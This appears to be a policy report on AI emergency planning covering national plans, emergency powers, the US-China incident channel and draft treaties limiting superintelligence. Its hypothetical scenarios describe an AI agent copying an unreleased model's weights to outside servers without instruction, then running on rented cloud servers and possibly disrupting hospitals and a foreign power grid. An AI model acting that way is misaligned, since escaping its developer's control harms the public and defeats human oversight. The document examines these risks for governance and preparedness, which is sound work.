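| Country | Named lead for an AI emergency | Dedicated plan | Rehearsal |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Unclear | Partial, with AI in the national plan and guidelines for companies | None publicly known |
| United States | Clayton for policy, nobody clearly for the response | None published | Cyber exercises and think-tank games |
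| United Kingdom | None announced | None published | None publicly known at home |
| Australia | Only for cyber incidents | None in February 2026 | None publicly known |

Governments may have classified plans. These could work well among the officials who know them, but a cloud company or hospital that has never seen such a plan cannot prepare for its part in it.

### An escaped model in the United States

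Suppose that one Saturday in January 2027, an AI agent at a Californian company copies the weights of an unreleased model to outside servers without being told to. By Sunday morning, copies of the model are running on servers rented from two cloud companies, and hospitals in two other states have lost their appointment systems. An engineer discovers the escape that afternoon, but nobody knows whether it caused the hospital outages.

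The company follows the federal guidance and tells NIST and the NSA, while the hospitals call the FBI and CISA. Each of these four federal agencies now has only half of the information. Michael's reporting system could combine the reports if it were ready by then and also received those from the hospitals.

| Decision | Who might make it | Why it is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Who leads? | The FBI and CISA, Michael, Kupor or Clayton | The cyber plan covers the hospitals, but perhaps not the escape |
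| Who investigates? | The FBI or the FTC | There may be no human culprit |
| Who shuts down the copies? | The cloud companies, a court or the White House | Nobody has tested which legal power would apply |
| Who informs the public? | The company, the hospitals, two governors or the White House | Each has a different part of the facts |
| Who ends the emergency? | Nobody named | It is hard to prove that no copy remains |

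The severity scale makes it harder to decide who should lead. The hospital failures might reach level 3, which would trigger the arrangements for significant cyber incidents. The escaped model might rate close to zero because so far it has only run on rented servers, even though it could be the more dangerous of the two and could have caused the hospital failures.

The Justice Department has set up a task force to coordinate AI cases. ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* describes it as the department's main contact with the Super Intelligence Force. When the task force asks, prosecutors should notify it before they open an investigation or bring charges, unless public safety is in immediate danger. This exception prevents dangerous delays, but it also means the normal link between prosecutors and the Force may not operate when the Force most needs it.

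National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* shows that the Justice Department is mainly concerned with misuse by foreign states, criminals and companies. In the example, no one has misused the model. The FBI has obtained warrants to remove malicious software from private computers, but here a judge might ask what crime had occurred and who had committed it.

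The cloud companies could probably close the accounts under their own terms of service, which would be the quickest solution. If one of them refused because a paying customer appeared to own the account, the government would have to find a legal power to compel it on a Sunday evening. Officials might want to keep one copy running for a few hours to see what it was doing, while the hospitals would want every copy switched off immediately, so someone would have to decide between these aims.

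The White House's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, provides for a clearinghouse in which agencies and companies coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. If the model had entered the hospitals through such a flaw, the clearinghouse could help other hospitals fix it, but participation is voluntary and the clearinghouse could not order anyone to stop the model.

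A rule that assigned a lead agency regardless of the cause would remove much of the confusion. For example, CISA could lead for the first 72 hours of any incident in which AI might be involved, then hand over to another agency if the evidence pointed elsewhere. Every company and agency would know whom to call, and both parts of the information about the incident would reach the same office on the first day, even if CISA were the wrong choice in some cases.

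### The case against emergency powers

The governors in the example might not wait for the federal government to act. The Cato Institute warns that many state emergency laws were written for floods, fires and enemy attacks but also cover almost any "man-made" event that threatens life or property. Many of these laws allow a governor who has declared an emergency to suspend regulations, restrict movement and take over private property.

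Emergency powers to close data centres would be easy to abuse if the conditions for using them were vague. Data centres are unpopular in many places because people associate them with rising electricity costs. After an alarming news report, a governor could gain votes by closing one in the name of safety, even if that data centre had nothing to do with the danger.

Cato's main precedent is COVID-19. Michigan's Supreme Court struck down a 1945 law that had let the governor extend emergency declarations indefinitely. In 2021 Pennsylvania's voters limited declarations to 21 days unless the legislature extended them, and legislatures in Kentucky, Ohio and elsewhere also set limits. Cato thinks these reforms came too late and were needlessly partisan because governors had already used the powers.

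It proposes that states set the following limits for AI before an emergency:

- Governors should need independent findings that the danger is real.
- A declaration should lapse after a short period, such as 14 days, unless the legislature approves it.
- Each renewal should require another vote and new evidence.
- The law should list the powers available for AI incidents and exclude the most sweeping ones, such as seizing property.

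Cato responds to the objection about speed by saying that governors could still act in the first hours of a crisis. This is convincing for the time limits, since a legislature would vote only after the response had begun, but less so for the independent findings. Even OpenAI needed nine days to recognise its own agents' part in the Hugging Face breach. A governor who had to wait for experts to confirm that AI was responsible could lose the chance to contain the crisis.

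The law could require proof of the harm at first and proof of its cause later. For example, experts can confirm within an hour that hospitals have lost their computer systems. That finding could allow a few narrow measures for 72 hours, such as isolating the affected servers and preserving their records. More drastic or longer measures would need independent evidence about the AI system.

### Rules as a safeguard

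Supporters of planning can reply to Cato that written rules protect against abuse, because without them a frightened government will use whatever broad powers it can find and courts will have no agreed standard for judging it. Chatham House, a British think tank, argues that improvising entirely would probably take too long in an AI crisis, so governments should have tools ready for particular situations. Cato largely agrees about the timing, since it wants legislators to set limits on the powers before anyone is tempted to abuse them.

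Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 limits how long emergency regulations last. They lapse seven days after ministers put them before Parliament unless both Houses approve them. Even approved regulations expire after 30 days, although ministers can make new ones.

Michigan's emergency powers law was written 75 years before the governor used it against COVID-19, and it set no time limit on emergencies. Preparing early therefore protects people only if legislators use the time to narrow the powers. A badly written plan could even make abuse easier, because officials could claim to be following an agreed procedure.

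The most far-reaching idea in this debate is nationalisation, which Wasil and colleagues thought likely if AI began to improve itself explosively. A 14-day time limit would do little to constrain it, because a government that has taken over a company's models, staff and data centres may have strong military and economic reasons to keep them, and the danger that justified the takeover may never clearly end. Nationalisation should be decided through ordinary legislation with a full debate, and an emergency plan could state this explicitly.

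### False confidence

Another objection is that planning for a disaster makes it look manageable. The sociologist Lee Clarke used the term "fantasy documents" in *Mission Improbable* (1999) for plans that reassure the public about disasters nobody knows how to handle, such as huge oil spills and nuclear war. A government that published a plan for containing a superintelligent AI could mislead people in the same way, because Somani and colleagues found that containment might not work once a system controlled enough resources.

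False confidence in an emergency plan can leave people worse off than having no plan. Suppose a developer's model has a 2% chance of escaping each year, and an escape would cause 100 units of harm. A good plan halves the harm to 50 units. But if the developer relies on the plan and takes more risks, raising the chance of escape to 5%, the expected annual harm rises from 2 units to 2.5.

Nobody seems to have measured whether AI emergency plans have this effect. The opposite is also possible, because people who try to write a detailed plan may discover how little they could do. Players in RAND's Robot Insurgency game wanted to attack the escaped agents but did not know how. An official who has been through that exercise has a better argument for spending on prevention than one who has never considered the question.

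Emergency plans should state their limits. Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that a government could not recall stolen model weights, and conclude that it should prepare for that case mainly by improving security beforehand. Other plans could also identify the point after which no known measure would work. Officials can test the measures they include. If a plan relies on cloud companies to isolate a model within an hour and they take nine hours in a drill, the government should find a faster method or stop relying on that one.

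## International channels and agreements prepared in advance

A national emergency plan cannot control servers in another country, so governments also need ways to warn each other about AI and agree on a joint response. One way to prepare is to set up an incident channel, an agreed line for governments to quickly tell each other about serious AI incidents. Another is to draft agreements that governments are not yet willing to sign.

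### The texts of September 2026

The United States and China agreed on an incident channel at a summit in Washington in September 2026. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had focused on the channel in talks with Chinese officials the weekend before. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covered the same talks. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, wrote that American officials announced their plans for the channel before the presidents met.

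Each government then published its own list of results. The White House published *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) also includes the main points of the American list.

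| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Choice of term | Both leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | No such agreement listed |

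The difference in terms could matter in a crisis, because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. A Chinese official who took the American term literally might think the channel did not cover an ordinary AI agent that had broken into a network.

Otherwise the two texts are almost identical, and both leave out the details. Berkowitz pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

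### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

Bessent described the plans more fully on 10 November, in a speech reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. The dialogue was also meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". But he warned against illusions about the two countries' differences. Trump had also said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted the United States to stay ahead.

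Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control. Trump told reporters that having at least minimal safeguards was positive. When they asked what "minimal" meant, he said he and Xi had not discussed definitions, the Czech news site iDNES.cz reported in *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

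The day after the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying both that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". The first statement would cover a drone choosing its route, while the second might cover only the start of an attack. Neither makes clear whether an officer who has ten seconds to approve a list of targets counts as involved.

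VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes the understanding between Trump and Xi that humans should stay in charge of military AI. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden had agreed on a narrower principle, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This principle is easier to interpret because it concerns a single kind of decision.

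| Position in early December 2026 | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Agreed in both governments' texts | An AI dialogue and an incident channel |
| Announced by one side | Exchange of testing methods, human involvement in military decisions, more cooperation on AI |
| Undefined in public | What counts as an incident, who answers, what a report must contain, how the other side could check it |

The promise of more cooperation comes from the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting, reported in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for stable relations. Neither government seems to have announced that the channel is working or that the dialogue held its November session. The presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

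### An agent in the other country's power grid

The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites Christopher LaRoche, a researcher who wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. He thought it unclear how, if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, either government would assure the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack.

Suppose that one night in January 2027, engineers at a Chinese power company find an AI agent in the network that controls a regional grid. The agent hasn't switched anything off, but its traffic comes from servers that an American AI company rents. Chinese officials need to know quickly whether they are under attack.

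They must first decide whether this is an incident. Under the American federal guidance of October 2026, it would be a control incident only if nobody had told the agent to do it, which is what Beijing wants to find out. China's own reporting rules depend on severity, and the agent has done no damage yet. A definition based on what the victim can see would work better. For example, the two governments could agree to call whenever either finds an AI agent from the other country inside a power, water or hospital network, whatever the cause.

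Officials in Beijing would then need a contact in the US government. The Treasury under Bessent negotiated the channel, the Super Intelligence Force is designing a system for warnings from companies, and the Pentagon has its own contacts with the Chinese military. The Force's charter ends in February 2027, so a phone number there might no longer reach anyone after that.

The American official who answers may know less than the caller, because even the company may need days to recognise its own agents, as OpenAI did in the Hugging Face breach. If the official immediately said that the agent was not American and had to correct this a week later, Chinese officials would have good reason to doubt the next denial. It would be safer to say that the government is checking, that the company is stopping all its agents in the meantime, and that someone will call back in two hours.

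Beijing would also learn very little from a denial alone, since Washington would deny the attack whether or not it had ordered it. If Chinese officials put the chance of a deliberate attack at 50%, a denial would leave it there. Their estimate should fall if the Americans also hand over the agent's full records within a day, because a government that had ordered the attack would be less willing to do so. If Washington would hand over the records in 10% of deliberate attacks and 80% of accidents, the estimate should fall from 50% to 11%.

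Those records could reveal how the American model works, and the Chinese reply could reveal weak points in the grid. Both sides would therefore want to agree in advance which records to exchange. Selective disclosure would be a problem here, as it is between rival companies.

| Question | What a channel could do |
|---|---|
| Does the other government know? | Settle it within minutes |
| Can anyone stop the agent? | Help, if the company can identify it |
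| Did anyone order the intrusion? | Carry evidence, but not prove the answer |
| Did the agent leave anything behind? | Carry records that engineers must still check |
| Who pays for the damage? | Nothing without a separate agreement |

The call would create common knowledge of the intrusion only between the US and Chinese governments. If the same model were running in Indian or Brazilian power companies, officials there would learn nothing unless one of those two governments told them.

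The US and Chinese militaries' arrangements for encounters at sea may be a better model for the AI channel than the Cold War "red telephone" to which people have compared it. According to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), the two sides have agreed rules of behaviour for ships and aircraft that meet, and they review their compliance each year. An officer who calls about a near-collision can therefore refer to a rule that both sides accept, but AI officials have no comparable rules yet. A separate working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and the militaries plan to conclude a memorandum on the subject.

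### Agreements drafted before they are possible

After receiving a warning through an international channel, governments would still have to work out a response. Chatham House argues that they should do much of this work beforehand, because governments in a crisis seldom create new mechanisms and more often use existing ones.

The main example is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which added hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), a group of powerful greenhouse gases, to the Montreal Protocol. An American-led draft was ready years before governments agreed politically, so they could adopt it fairly quickly once they did. Informal talks alongside the official ones let countries explore ideas without committing to them. Chatham House suggests that the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI could serve the same purpose.

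Chatham House says an "off-the-shelf" text needs three things. States must have settled its core beforehand, including the main duties, the technical language and a general approach to enforcement. It should have separate parts that governments can choose and amend to suit the crisis. It should also rely on established enforcement bodies where possible, since new ones take time to build.

Governments can agree on a draft without signing it, and can sign it before settling who will pay or how much sovereignty they will give up. This makes early work easier, because officials who help write a text are not promising to use it. But if governments postpone the hardest questions when they sign, other states have less assurance, and those questions will be just as hard to settle in a crisis.

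International organisations could prepare some measures without a treaty. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, already has crisis arrangements that it could extend to market shocks caused by AI. The UN's technology office could write procedures for AI incidents that cross borders.

The HFC example applies only partly to AI, because the amendment changed a treaty that nearly every country had already joined and that had regular meetings, scientific advisers and a fund to help poorer members. A new AI treaty would have none of these. Its drafters might also prepare for the wrong crisis. Dividing the treaty into separate parts would reduce this risk, since governments could adopt the rules on stolen models without adopting those on biological weapons.

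### A draft treaty against superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed draft agreement. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, published it in November 2025. The agreement would stop work on more capable general-purpose AI, possibly for decades, while letting people keep using existing systems.

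The draft limits AI training by the total number of calculations, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Below 10²² FLOP | Free |

These limits are low enough that they would have outlawed DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues chose cautious figures because nobody knows how much computing power would produce a dangerous system.

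A fixed limit would also weaken over time. Better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. At that rate, developers could build a model as capable as DeepSeek-R1 within the 10²⁴ limit after about 15 months. Sudden advances are harder to plan for. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself equalled about two years of such progress.

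The draft therefore also restricts research that could lead to superintelligence or make the treaty impossible to verify, but exempts safe AI built for a particular purpose, such as self-driving cars. The research restrictions are its most controversial part. Scher and colleagues say such restrictions are normally a bad idea, but they see no alternative because limiting only computing power would still allow progress through research.

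#### How inspectors would check

To verify compliance, governments would first find existing AI chips through sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity use, intelligence, inspections and whistleblowers, and would track new ones from the factory. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. The H100 was a leading AI chip in 2023, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

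If each of those chips performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, together they would need about two years to reach the 10²⁴ limit, but only about a week to reach 10²². A small hidden cluster therefore could not easily break the main prohibition. Inspectors would find unapproved medium-sized runs much harder to catch than very large ones, although linking many small clusters could make very large runs hard to catch too.

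Inspectors would have continuing physical access to monitored sites and check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later reduce the number of inspections needed. Checking research would depend more on people. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of researchers have the necessary skills, so governments could interview them and protect those who report violations.

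#### Entry, enforcement and exit

The United States and China would lead the coalition as the first members of its executive council, which could later admit other important states. The draft aims for worldwide membership. Countries that joined could receive security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, while reluctant ones might face economic sanctions. The United States and China both have to take part. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only those two countries paused, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

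Under the draft treaty, enforcement would start with diplomacy, export controls, sanctions and visa bans. If these failed, members could take other steps to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the forbidden work. That wording could cover sabotage or force, which would be far more dangerous against a nuclear power than against a small state. The draft also leaves existing chips in use, so a country that openly broke the treaty might quickly build a dangerous system before others could stop it.

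The restrictions would end when AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous. Possible conditions for ending them include a years-long record of solving problems in alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and a closely monitored international project to build superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues admit that the treaty would sacrifice benefits, give up America's lead, expose sensitive information and increase the danger of state surveillance. They also accept that there is no political will for it yet, and suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building. Bessent's proposed exchange of testing methods would fit that early stage, although he has shown no sign of wanting the later stages.

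### Triggers and red lines

A conditional treaty lets countries commit now to a pause in AI development that starts only if a danger appears. In 2025 Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed one in *International Agreements on AI Safety*. Developers using more than a set amount of computing power would face audits of their models, security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could halt development if the risks became unacceptable.

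A government that doubts the danger should find a treaty that requires a pause only if an agreed trigger is met easier to accept than an immediate ban. Suppose it rates the harm a pause would do to it at 50 and sees a 10% chance that the trigger will ever be met. The expected harm from signing is then only 5. A more worried government might put the chance at 80% and sign for the protection. The two governments can therefore agree on a response even though they disagree about how likely the danger is.

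The main difficulty is detecting in time that the trigger has been met. If confirmation takes four months and the relevant ability doubles in that time, countries that want to stop at a level of 100 must set the trigger at 50. The state whose company meets the trigger first will also have the most to lose by pausing, and so the strongest reason to dispute the result.

Scher and colleagues object more generally to waiting. Once a dangerous model exists, governments must control everyone who can run it as well as everyone who might train another, which requires much more intrusive inspection. Waiting also gives chips time to spread and states time to build secret facilities. This is a good argument against late triggers, but not against early ones, such as a company's first plan for a training run above an agreed size.

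The Global Call for AI Red Lines, issued during the UN General Assembly in September 2025, is less specific than either treaty. More than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and AI researchers, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on AI behaviours and uses to prohibit. They suggested examples, such as AI systems controlling nuclear weapons or copying themselves without permission, but left governments to decide what to prohibit and how to enforce it.

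| | When restrictions begin | Who would decide | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty of November 2025 | When it takes effect | A council led by the United States and China | Political will |
| Conditional treaty | When audits find unacceptable risk | A network of safety institutes | Confirming the danger in time |
| Red lines | When governments adopt them | Governments, in an agreement still to be written | Agreeing on definitions and penalties |

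Governments do not seem close to meeting the deadline. The Trump–Xi understanding on military decisions resembles one of the proposed lines, but it has no public text or enforcement.

Chatham House proposes that crossing a red line should trigger procedures prepared in advance. If an AI system helped someone design a biological weapon, for example, states could be required to immediately share what they knew about the threat. Governments may find it easier to agree on a line with a modest, automatic response than on one that requires a worldwide halt, and they would learn from early cases whether others kept their word.

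### Evidence that many states can share

Any trigger needs evidence that rival governments accept. Three international efforts could supply some of it.

A minister who cites the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, can assume foreign colleagues have access to the same findings. The first full edition appeared in January 2025, and shorter updates are published between editions. But even the 2026 edition predates that year's incidents.

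The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. The panel's 40 members assess evidence but do not prescribe policies. Governments can discuss the panel's findings at the dialogue's meetings, which are planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Discussing the findings together is more likely to create common knowledge than sending each government a report. However, yearly meetings are too slow for an emergency, and VOA reported that Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

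The network of AI safety institutes can produce new evidence because its members test models themselves. It started in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. Its ten founding members included the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union, but not China. The Chinese government might therefore see a finding as a claim by its competitors, even if every member accepted it.

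| Body | What it could make common | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Conclusions from published research | Too slow for a new incident |
| UN panel and dialogue | A scientific assessment and a public discussion of it | No power to inspect companies |
| Network of institutes | Results of joint tests | China was not a founding member |

Chatham House wants the network to take on a role in crises. Allied institutes could form rapid-response teams, as health and cybersecurity agencies already do, and help to establish publicly what caused an incident. They could build on their existing agreements with developers. But a team with access only to laboratories in allied countries could not settle a dispute about a Chinese model.

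The United States and China could begin joint testing without handing over their models. If both used the same test for whether an AI agent tries to escape, each could run it privately on its own models. If one country later warned that a model had failed, the other would know what the failure meant and could repeat the test. Sharing tests for biological dangers, however, might reveal harmful knowledge.

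### What to do first

Some campaigners want an immediate prohibition. Andrea Miotti, head of the advocacy group ControlAI, argues in the online magazine Persuasion that governments can still monitor compliance because few companies make the essential equipment. The American company Nvidia designs most of the most advanced chips, TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all of them, and ASML in the Netherlands builds the machines needed to make them. Large data centres also use as much power as small cities and are visible in satellite images. Miotti thinks better algorithms and smaller chips could make monitoring impossible within a few years.

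This is a strong reason for governments to start counting chips early, even if they do not yet want a ban. China may also reduce the concentration. Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that the country was trying to build its own chip industry, although he thought it was many years behind.

Miotti also compares a ban with nuclear non-proliferation, noting that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But nuclear treaties let five states keep their weapons, and several others acquired them later. A ban with that many exceptions would fail if a single superintelligent system could overpower every government, as Miotti believes.

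Support for a ban on superintelligence is growing among some politicians. More than 150 British and Canadian lawmakers have called for binding limits, according to Persuasion. In late November Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, wrote that Congress must ban superintelligence and could not wait until 2027 to do so.

Others would begin with communication channels and shared testing. Kelly and colleagues argue that the United States and China should get used to talking regularly before their first AI crisis. Such contacts take little effort, and they could reduce the risk of an accidental conflict whether or not superintelligence is near. But they leave companies free to continue developing more powerful AI, and politicians could point to a hotline as proof that they had already acted.

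Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told AFP that an arms-control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", as The Straits Times reported. He also thought Trump found it easier to approve talks because he was confident in America's lead. If so, cooperation could become harder as China catches up, even though each side would then have more to fear from the other.

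The fear of falling behind during a slowdown is the hardest obstacle. In June, US Treasury Secretary Bessent said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026). In November he still called America's lead the best defence against Chinese models that attackers were using.

A slowdown is much easier to accept when inspectors can detect cheating before it changes who is ahead. Suppose the United States is six months ahead of China and both agree to stop, but China secretly continues at full speed. The United States would still be two months ahead if inspectors found out after four months, but two months behind if they took eight. China would have a similar worry, since secret American work would extend a lead that China was already struggling to close.

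Chinese officials may also suspect that chip inspections are another way to hold their country back. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips through data centres abroad, and two Chinese ministries objected. American officials could address this suspicion by accepting the same inspections at home.

In Miami, Trump and Xi could make the incident channel usable without settling any of these arguments. Each government would name an office staffed at all hours, and the two offices would agree on a short form for reporting an AI agent found in the other country's infrastructure. Either office could then place an unannounced test call to check, before a real emergency, that someone answers.
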